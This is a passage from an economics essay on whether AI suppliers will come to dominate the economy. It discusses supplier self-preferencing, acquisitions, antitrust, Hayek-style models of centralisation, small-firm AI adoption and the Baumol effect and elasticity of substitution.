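Besanson's model is weakest on the second outcome. It has only one supplier, so it represents developers who take their work elsewhere only indirectly, through η. Besanson defends this simplification for products that depend on one AI model's particular features, but concedes that it fits less well as companies adopt software that can send work to any AI model.

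The model's logic is more useful than its estimates for individual companies, which are better ignored. Under the paper's baseline costs, the gap in service quality between a supplier's own application and its rivals' equals the left side of the condition minus the right side. Besanson reports gaps of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the inputs for Google (α of 0.8, m of 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side can't exceed about 0.08 at any market share, so the formula can't produce a gap of 0.27. Besanson calls the figures illustrative.

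In a version with two periods, which looks much like hold-up, the supplier treats everyone equally while developers are deciding what to build on, then worsens rivals' service until they are barely willing to stay. Some developers will foresee this and never build anything. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it had happened. Early in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to stronger models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson notes that an ordinary shortage of capacity would look the same. As of April, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own programming tool. An auditor could test for such favouritism by sending identical requests through a supplier's own product and through the access it sells, repeatedly for months.

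Suppliers can also withhold a model entirely. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, which shut out roughly 95% of its paying customers. Its stated reason was security, and the partners included Google and Microsoft, so a plan to handicap competitors seems unlikely. But a safety restriction can still give a supplier an unintended commercial advantage. 龙 points out that Anthropic weakened its Fable model at cybersecurity tasks, and that suppliers don't have to apply the same limits to the models inside their own products.

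### Suppliers that buy customers or compete with them

Programming tools are the clearest case so far. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Code in competition with Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Replit, all of which offered Anthropic's models. By early 2026, Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools, by Besanson's figures. In April 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI supplier xAI, secured an option to buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it, and it chose to buy for $60 billion, according to WPLG's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). When the deal closed in August, Cursor (2026) said it would use SpaceX's computing power to build stronger models that were cheaper to run.

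Anthropic's largest customers may be among the companies it competes with. Two customers, which the prospectus doesn't name, each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $1.1 billion together. 程 repeats some investors' guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both offer models from several suppliers, so either could move work away from Anthropic quickly. If the guess is right, handicapping them in 2025 would have put about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue at risk. That deterrent may be weaker now, because $1.1 billion a year matters much less when Anthropic takes in about $17 billion a quarter. These customers' spending has probably grown too, but outsiders don't know by how much.

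Other customers are in a similar position. One of Anthropic's own applications competes with the main features of the design company Canva, and Anthropic has moved into drug discovery. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its most advanced technology for its own products. Cursor and Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, responded by training their own models. These early defensive moves show that both companies take the risk seriously enough to spend money on it, though not that Anthropic has cut anyone off.

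AI suppliers already earn a substantial share of their revenue from their own applications. Besanson estimates that ChatGPT brings in about 66% of OpenAI's revenue, with the other 34% coming from developers who pay for access to its models. Anthropic is closer to a wholesaler, with about 80% of its revenue coming from businesses and developers and 20% from its consumer chatbot, but the 80% includes finished products such as Claude Code. Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, and Anthropic as a whole was bringing in about $30 billion a year in March. These figures imply a share of 8% for Claude Code, but its share in February was probably higher because Anthropic's total revenue was rising fast.

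Taking over every independent AI application would add little to the suppliers' share of the economy. By DeLong's figures, application companies keep only about $10 billion a year, or 0.01% of the world economy. *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow* (Beliūnas, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm Sequoia that put the software market at roughly $650 billion, about 0.65% of the world economy, and the services market at $10 trillion to $20 trillion, or 10% to 20%. To control a large share of the economy, AI suppliers would therefore have to take over the work of accountants, call centres and consultancies, as well as compete with software companies such as Cursor and Canva.

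### Competition, licences and antitrust

Suppliers have competed fiercely in 2026. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their leading models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026). Two weeks later, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its models. Its revenue still rose 45% in three months, so the slowdown is better evidence that new spending can go to other suppliers than that existing customers are leaving.

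Customers can also use less AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. If a company saves little by using AI, its supplier can't take much of its savings.

Despite the price war, at least one AI supplier has begun to keep some of the gains. Anthropic lost heavily in 2025 but reported an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 11%. That margin is ordinary for a large company, however, and Anthropic is still far from capturing most of its customers' savings.

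Customers have some protection that doesn't depend on rival suppliers. Beliūnas argues that thin products built on someone else's model lose their advantage with each new release, while companies such as Harvey, Sierra and OpenEvidence grow stronger because they run regulated work and hold their customers' records or answer for the results. The newsletter is advice for founders and offers little data, but the distinction makes sense. A supplier's model might draft a contract as well as a law firm does, but the supplier would still lack the clients' files and a licence to practise. The licence requirement keeps the supplier from selling legal services directly, but it doesn't stop the supplier from charging the law firm more. A supplier with enough capital could also buy a licensed business where the law allows it.

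Antitrust law might stop a supplier from cutting off its competitors. 龙 expects that Anthropic would face a large-scale investigation if it cut off competitors' access to its models. Besanson thinks regulatory pressure has already helped persuade Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, to add Claude to its Copilot products, which it did between September 2025 and March 2026. Besanson attributes the change to competition combined with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how large platforms can treat rivals, but competition alone could explain it just as well. Acquisitions have met less resistance. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor about four months after first announcing its option to buy the company.

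Besanson would go further and require large suppliers to serve rival applications as well as they serve their own, with audits to check. Goldstein and Salib prefer to leave the market alone for now, because the prospect of some market power encourages companies to invest in better models. Their essay deliberately leaves out vertical integration, whose effects they find hard to predict, though they mention Google's chips, which gave Nvidia a new competitor, as a case where integration helped. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that one company will end up making all the models, but Carvalho's black hole could also grow through acquisitions.

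### If advanced AI becomes cheap to build

Carvalho also considers a world in which suppliers have no lasting protection from competitors. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, shortly before Carvalho wrote, suggested that companies could match leading models with far less computing than previously thought. If that remained true, small organisations could run advanced AI on their own computers, and suppliers could no longer pressure them by threatening to cut them off. Carvalho doubts that it will remain true for the most advanced systems, because running them may take a great deal of computing even if training them doesn't, and because governments might restrict open models for security reasons, which would legally protect the leading suppliers from competition.

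Even without a moat, profits could collect in a few companies. In the late 1990s investors expected Cisco and other sellers of internet equipment to become enormously profitable. Google, Facebook and Amazon made the money instead, because their services became more useful as more people joined, or were hard to leave for other reasons. Carvalho thinks large application companies could do the same in AI, and could eventually buy the developers whose models they use.

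Revenue doesn't yet support the prediction that application companies will earn more than their suppliers, since model developers kept twice as much as application companies early in 2026. But revenue in the late 1990s wouldn't have supported the same prediction about the internet, because equipment sellers such as Cisco made money first. The comparison also fits Nvidia better than OpenAI, which gets two thirds of its revenue from ChatGPT and is trying to be both a supplier, like Cisco, and a company that serves users directly, like Google.

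Carvalho thinks this outcome is unlikely to produce a black hole, because no small group would control the models that everyone else needs. It could still produce very large companies. In the past, a software firm with a better product had to spend years hiring salespeople, engineers and support staff before it could take over a market. If agents do that work, a company with a slight edge can expand almost as fast as it can rent computing power. Carvalho therefore expects applications could become more concentrated than today's digital economy, even with cheap models that anyone can use.

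## Whether AI favours large firms in every industry

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can run an economy well, because millions of people each hold a small piece of the knowledge the planner would need. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Statistics leave out this kind of knowledge because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the "man on the spot", and that prices would give that person enough information about everything else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without having to know why it is scarce.

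Hayek's argument against state planning also applies to a large company and its branches. Much of what branch managers know about their customers never reaches headquarters, which gives independent owners an advantage. If AI removed that advantage, large companies could win in one industry after another, even if dozens of suppliers sold the AI at cost.

### Who should own the café

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a model of ownership. Its example is a café company with a headquarters and two local managers. Either the headquarters or the managers can own the premises and ovens. Managers can put effort into learning what their neighbourhood likes, and the headquarters can invest in the business as a whole. Contracts can't specify these efforts in advance, so each party makes them only if it expects a reward later.

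The parties first agree who owns the cafés, then choose how much effort to make, and finally bargain over the earnings. Ownership matters because the bargaining could fail. A manager who owns the café could carry on alone, while one who doesn't would leave with nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. A given manager joins last in two of them, directly after the headquarters but before the other manager in one, and before the headquarters in three. So a manager's reward for an extra hour of effort has three parts:

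- a third of what the hour adds when all three parties work together
- a sixth of what it adds when only this manager and the headquarters do
- half of what it adds when the manager works alone

Let v be what the hour adds when the manager and the headquarters have one café between them. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more the hour is worth if the headquarters controls both cafés and can run them together. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of v that a manager could achieve alone, from 0 to 1. The part of the reward that comes from all three working together is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is λv/6 if the headquarters owns them, and v/6 + αv/2 if the managers do. The first is larger when

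λ > 1 + 3α

The headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore produces more in total whenever this condition holds (Proposition 1).

If v is $60 and α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6 for the condition to hold. Managers who own their cafés get $10 + $6 = $16 for the extra hour. If λ is 2, managers who don't own them get $20, and central ownership is better. If λ is 1.5, they get $15 and the condition fails, but central ownership might still be better because extra investment by the headquarters could make up for the managers' lost effort.

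Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's idea of local knowledge to their model. Suppose only the manager knows what the neighbourhood wants, and the café earns nothing without that knowledge. If the headquarters owns both cafés but reaches a deal with only one manager, the other café is useless to it, so λ drops out of the manager's reward. Managers who don't own their cafés now get $10 for the extra hour, and managers who do still get $16. The headquarters has the same reason to invest whoever owns the cafés. Proposition 2 is that if local knowledge can't be transferred, the managers should own the cafés, however large the gain from coordination.

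| Where the local knowledge is | Manager's reward if the headquarters owns the cafés | Manager's reward if the managers own them |
|---|---|---|
| In the manager's head | $10 | $16 |
| In a database, λ = 1.5 | $15 | $16 |
| In a database, λ = 2 | $20 | $16 |

AI can move a company from the top row to one of the others. It can make written records searchable, study transcripts of the best staff at work to learn skills they could never explain, and find patterns that no person would notice. A café chain might learn from its tills, cameras and delivery records what a good manager used to know by instinct. The headquarters can then own that knowledge together with the ovens, so Proposition 1 applies instead of Proposition 2. Central ownership becomes possible, but it is clearly better only if λ is large enough.

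AI also helps headquarters deal with more branches at once. If a company has N cafés but the headquarters can only keep track of K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can track 20 of them needs a λ above 6.0, while one that can track all 100 needs only 1.2.

The model has only one headquarters, so it can explain why a chain would own its cafés but not whether the country ends up with one chain or fifty. A few firms would come to dominate only if λ stayed high as a company grew. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that λ is the same however many cafés the headquarters coordinates, and acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Coordination probably helps two cafés on the same street a lot but a café and a hospital very little, so the model is a better argument for large firms within industries than for a few firms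 across all of them.

### The evidence for centralisation, and Goldfarb's reply

Most of the early evidence that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review comes from older information technology. In the 1980s the retailer Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart and other chains later centralised decisions in similar ways. Companies that spend heavily on information technology have also grown, mainly in sales rather than staff, and concentration has risen across much of US industry.

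The Mrs. Fields case shows that a headquarters will take over local decisions once it can see what is happening in the shops. The industry figures are weaker evidence, because concentration can rise for reasons unrelated to where a company makes its decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test directly whether firms that adopt AI become more centralised.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that could keep decisions local. AI may keep struggling with rare cases, unusual tastes and cues that people read from faces. Even if AI made every decision, machines that must react within milliseconds would have to decide on the spot, because messages take time to travel. Merger control, privacy rules and professional licences can prevent centralisation, and people may want a human judge or pilot. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy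 as AI improves.

In their slides for a September 2025 workshop, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) answered the objection about AI's limits by noting that it disputes the workshop's premise that AI becomes able to do all cognitive work. That is fair for a paper about transformative AI, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the premise. They answered another objection, that AI might strengthen the branches as much as the centre, with evidence that single AI agents often outperform teams of agents. This evidence seems irrelevant, since an independent café owner can run a single agent just as a chain can.

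In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that knowledge can also flow outwards from headquarters. A franchise manual already sets out many local decisions, while the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers, are often at headquarters. If AI makes those skills available to everyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals working with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

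In the model's terms, Goldfarb argues that AI raises α as well as λ. Suppose AI raises λ from 1.5 to 2. That would be enough for central ownership if α stayed at 0.2, but if AI also raises α to 0.5, central ownership requires λ above 2.5. Managers then get $25 for the extra hour if they own their cafés and $20 if they don't. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could transfer headquarters' knowledge to the branches, but they expect coordination to favour the centre wherever branches depend heavily on each other. Neither side has measured λ or α in a real industry.

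Goldfarb adds that better coordination doesn't require common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions. But those sellers are exposed to hold-up, where the platform uses their dependence on it to demand better terms for itself. One company can therefore have a great deal of control over thousands of independently owned businesses.

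Goldfarb makes this argument on the condition that small firms can get good AI. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, which has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Goldfarb expects access to stay wide if several suppliers keep competing and regulators allow open models.

### Small firms with cheap AI

Cheap AI could remove a long-standing advantage of large firms, the ability to spread a fixed cost over more sales. Suppose a chain of 500 cafés spends $5 million a year, or $10,000 per café, on a team that plans menus, prices and staffing. An independent café would have to hire its own analyst for, say, $150,000 a year, so it goes without. If an AI system can do the work for $3,000 a year, the independent can afford it, and the chain's cost advantage shrinks from $140,000 per café to $3,000 at most. The chain still has more data and cheaper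 coffee beans, but the independent can now do the same planning.

Large firms use AI more often than small ones, though the pattern is uneven among small firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the bureau's six most recent surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of US firms using AI in the previous two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
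| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than those with 5 to 19 employees. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used it. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the bureau began asking that month about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services.

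A gap of this kind would appear even if workers in small and large firms used AI equally. Suppose one worker in 100 uses it. About 4% of firms with four workers would then have at least one user, compared with about 92% of firms with 250. The reported gap is far narrower, so AI use per worker may well be higher in the smallest firms. But managers answering the survey for a large company may overlook a few workers who use chatbots, so the survey can't establish this.

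AI adoption varies more by industry than by firm size. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses spending data from the corporate card company Ramp. More than half of the businesses in the data were paying for AI in September 2026, and use was spreading fastest among medium-sized and large ones. But the gaps between industries were much wider, with software, publishing and finance at the top and construction, hotels and restaurants at the bottom. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a special Census survey, finds that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. Of all the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

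Firms that use AI also don't necessarily gain from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the four-country survey in which 69% of firms reported using AI, found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. More productive firms used AI more, which could widen their lead, but so did younger firms, which are usually small. In the Census Bureau's winter survey, 2.3% of firms said that AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said that it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. The answers were similar for firms of different sizes (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In *Empowering Small Business* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, credits AI with creating jobs at small firms, but growing firms may simply be more likely to adopt it.

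### New businesses

The best evidence that AI helps very small firms comes from China. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others, or about 51,000 nationwide, which is 6% of all new firms.

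Small firms, with less than 1 million yuan of registered capital, accounted for the whole increase, while registrations of larger firms fell. New firms had fewer shareholders, smaller founding teams and more first-time founders. The effect largely disappeared when Cai and colleagues used other patents in place of AI patents, so it doesn't just reflect how innovative a neighbourhood is.

The national figure is less certain, because comparing neighbouring cells can't fully separate new firms from firms that would otherwise have registered a few streets away. OpenAI also doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so much of the effect would have had to come through Chinese models released later, or through the attention that ChatGPT drew to AI. The figure counts registered firms, some of which may never sell anything.

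US figures have the same problem. Americans filed 5.6 million business applications in 2025, and PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) cites a note by the trading firm Citadel Securities that links the growth since ChatGPT's launch to AI, because applications grew most in the sectors most exposed to it. But applications had already jumped during the pandemic. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) counts 534,947 applications in September 2026, almost the same number as in the previous November, although large firms' use of AI rose by about a third between February and October. The bureau expects only 29,022 of September's applicants, about 5%, to become employers within a year. That 5% excludes one-person businesses that use AI instead of hiring, so it could miss the kind of firm that AI makes possible.

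Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found no unusual job creation or job loss in US industries more exposed to language models, at either new or existing workplaces, in payrolls up to early 2026. They point out that this could be because adoption is slow or because AI has no effect on payrolls. Other studies they review find 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting a business.

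New firms would have to survive and grow before they could make the economy less concentrated. September's rate implies about 350,000 new employers a year. If each added $300,000 of value, they would make up about 0.35% of a $30 trillion economy. Their share can grow over time, as it did in the computing era, when firms that had entered since 1978 held 42% of US payroll by 1998. But large companies can also buy the newcomers that succeed, as SpaceX did with Cursor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that "add-on" deals, in which a private equity owner buys a company to merge it into one it already has, rose from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. If such acquisitions continue, AI could increase both the number of new firms and the share of the economy held by the largest.

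## Why a cheaper input can shrink as a share of the economy

Even if AI came to do most of the work in an economy, AI suppliers might not receive most of the income. A supplier's income depends on the price it charges as well as how much it sells, and things that become easy to produce usually become cheap.

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the reverse case, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive and make up a larger share of spending. This is called the Baumol effect. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, so musicians' productivity barely grows. Their pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods.

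Suppose an hour of work produces one lamp or one haircut, and each sells for $20. A household buys ten of each a year, so lamps take half of what it spends on the two. Then factories start making ten lamps with each hour of work. Lamps now cost $2, while haircuts still cost $20. If the household still buys ten of each, lamps take only about 9% of that spending. It would have to buy 100 lamps a year to bring them back to half. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to AI, and suggest that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what we do well.

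### How the share depends on σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people would buy those extra lamps. It is roughly the percentage by which purchases of one thing rise, relative to everything else, when its relative price falls by 1%. Let s be an activity's share of spending before the price changes, and p its new price as a fraction of the old one. If σ stays constant, the new share is

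s × p^(1−σ) ÷ (s × p^(1−σ) + 1 − s)

The formula contains p^(1−σ) because spending is price times quantity, and the price is multiplied by p while the relative quantity is multiplied by p^(−σ). The table applies the formula to an activity that starts with 30% of spending and becomes a hundred times cheaper.

| σ | Rise in use, relative to everything else | New share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 1.7% |
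| 0.5 | 10 times | 4% |
| 1 | 100 times | 30% |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 81% |

If four firms supplied 80% of this activity and all their revenue counted as value added, they would account for about 3% of the economy at an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and 65% at a σ of 1.5.

The formula uses the price customers pay, which may fall much less than the supplier's cost. If a monopolist's costs fell a hundredfold and it cut its price by only 10%, the activity would still account for about 29% of spending at a σ of 0.5, and nearly all of that would be profit. A σ below 1 even gives a monopolist a reason to raise its price, because customers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises. It could keep raising the price until customers would go back to hiring people. AI's share therefore shrinks in this way only if suppliers compete, as they have so far.

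Spending on AI is currently growing as its price falls. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, output grew about twentyfold a year and spending grew 2.4-fold, which implies that the price per unit fell about eightfold. If the lower price were the only reason for the extra use, σ would be about 1.4. But people were also discovering a new product, and developers used much of the computing for research, so 1.4 is probably too high for a mature market.

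### Weak links

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, one bad component can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones's weak links follow the same logic. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite.

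At a σ of 0.5, inputs combine like the legs of a journey. If the drive to the airport takes an hour and the flight takes another hour, an instantaneous flight would halve the journey time, and no further improvement to the plane could shorten it.

People who do the remaining tasks can earn more as a result. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI could take over everything they do.

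Jones also asks what would happen if software became unlimited and free. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and he concludes that the country would be about 2% richer. The calculation comes from a formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, where the proportional gain from making a share s of the economy infinitely productive is

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5 and s is 0.02, this is 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2%. The formula holds the output of every other task constant, so in this calculation the people who used to write software do nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment moved to other work and were equally productive there, the exponent would become 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and the gain would be about 4%.

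| What becomes unlimited | σ | Gain if other output stays the same | Gain if freed resources move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |

The difference is small either way for software, but very large for all cognitive work. Jones's published article estimates a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, assuming it makes up half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The true gain would probably be higher because some accountants would retrain as electricians, though some of them would do the new job poorly.

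In both versions, if competition drives the price of the unlimited activity to zero, its share of spending also falls to zero. A company that supplied all the world's software would then earn almost nothing from it, even though the software was essential.

### Automation since 1950

Machines have been getting better for a long time, yet capital's share of income hasn't collapsed. Jones and Tonetti explain why with a model in which output requires a fixed list of tasks. Either machines or people can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, which means that more of one task can't easily make up for less of another.

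When a firm automates a task, the machine and the worker cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain, is then

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

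The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, growth was roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or 1.2% a year. Almost all of it came from machines improving faster than people.

Most of these numbers come from official statistics, but no statistics record which tasks firms had automated. To estimate this, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list, for each sector, at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950, such as fitting tyres in a car plant. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. In private business, the average estimate rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing each year.

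Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. With σ below 1, spending on those tasks would have shrunk as the machines got cheaper, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been near zero instead of the actual 42%. Further improvements in the machines would have added less to growth because they applied to a shrinking part of the economy.

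The 87% estimate is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950 under the freeze. If firms automated tasks at only half the estimated rate, machines' advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no result for the freeze in that case. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key weak link in their results. The loss was also smaller in farming, at 28%, and in the four industries for which they stopped automation in 1987, at between 20% and 57%.

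The mechanism is more reliable than the percentage. Capital's share shrinks as machines get cheaper at the tasks they already do and grows as they take over new ones. AI's share would likewise depend on which effect is stronger. In the next table, σ is 0.5, all tasks took equal spending when people did them, and AI does its tasks for either a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of what people cost.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI's share of spending, 100 times cheaper | AI's share of spending, 10,000 times cheaper |
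|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If AI did 90% of all tasks, its share of spending could range from about half to less than a tenth, depending on how cheap it became. Doing the last few tasks affects that share far more than doing the first half of them.

### Two simulated futures

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop where better machines help people find new ideas and those ideas lead to better machines. In one simulation, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.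 Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. In the version Jones presented in May, it reaches 13% by 2040.

Each simulation has three possible endings:

- If machines can never do 3% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls towards zero, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year.
- If machines eventually do everything, capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes.
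- If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero, capital's share settles at about 36%.

The first ending is bad for AI suppliers because machines would do 97% of the tasks, but almost all the income would go to the people doing the other 3%. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whichever ending follows, so no one could use early growth figures to predict which way capital's share would go. In the faster simulation, full automation makes income infinite before 2060, which is impossible, so the model stops being useful at that point.

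### Computing's share of the economy

Computing is the best historical case of an input that became almost free. In US data going back to 1985, the share of private business income that went to owners of computer equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though people use far more computing power. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1.

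Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, which studies AI, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a gloomier account of the same history. He restated Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it so quickly.

The decline may already have stopped. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they miss the recent boom in data centres. Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending on AI computing in 2025 at about 0.7% of US GDP, which would reverse more than half of the fall since 2000 if none of it replaced other computing spending. The figures also leave out software. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) point out that the share of income going to software and related assets has been rising. Cheap computers may have moved income from the hardware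 to the programs that run on it. If so, what this history implies for an AI company depends on which layer of the technology it owns.

### How little anyone knows about σ

Jones and Tonetti base their σ on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of many studies puts the average at 0.3, and more recent ones find between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks as wages rise, so σ between a fixed set of tasks should be lower. This argument is reasonable but leaves a wide range, and their own baseline has moved from 0.5 in the January slides to 0.3 in the March paper and 0.2 in a later version. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP and becomes unlimited while other output stays the same, those three values imply GDP gains of 50%, 19% and 11%.

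In principle, economists could estimate σ by tracking AI's income relative to labour's as AI gets cheaper. Bontadini and colleagues built a price index from 21 model releases since March 2023, adjusted for the models' abilities, and found that prices fell 38.5% a year. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 56%. At 38.5% a year, AI would become about 11 times cheaper in five years. If wages didn't change, AI's income relative to labour's would fall by about 70% at a σ of 0.5 and more than triple at a σ of 1.5, so the two cases should eventually be easy to tell apart.

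A few frontier developers account for most of the investment, so economy-wide figures mainly reflect how those firms behave. Other firms have to redesign their work before AI is much use to them, and statisticians don't measure that effort well. Bontadini and colleagues find their evidence so far consistent with weak links and with too little of this reorganisation. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel that the data these economic models need on how consumer demand responds to prices don't exist.

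σ might also rise as AI spreads. A machine that can only weld competes only with welders. If a general-purpose AI can move into any task as soon as the task becomes expensive, AI and labour are much closer substitutes across the whole economy than any two tasks are. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this, since the elasticity between capital and labour in it exceeds σ whenever firms can automate more tasks.

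Barnett (2025) argued that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between remote and on-site work is far above 1, so abundant AI doing remote work could raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that an elasticity measured across the whole economy today can't rule out a bottleneck. For example, shoppers switch easily between shops and websites, which makes remote and on-site work look like good substitutes, but somebody still has to deliver the online orders, however many web designers there are. I find the objection convincing for large changes in the supply of remote work, though it doesn't show that Barnett's number is wrong for small ones.

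### Old chips that rent for more

Computing power from older AI chips has recently become more expensive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its value keeps falling. Patel says Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago. He says this is because better models make each hour of computing worth more.

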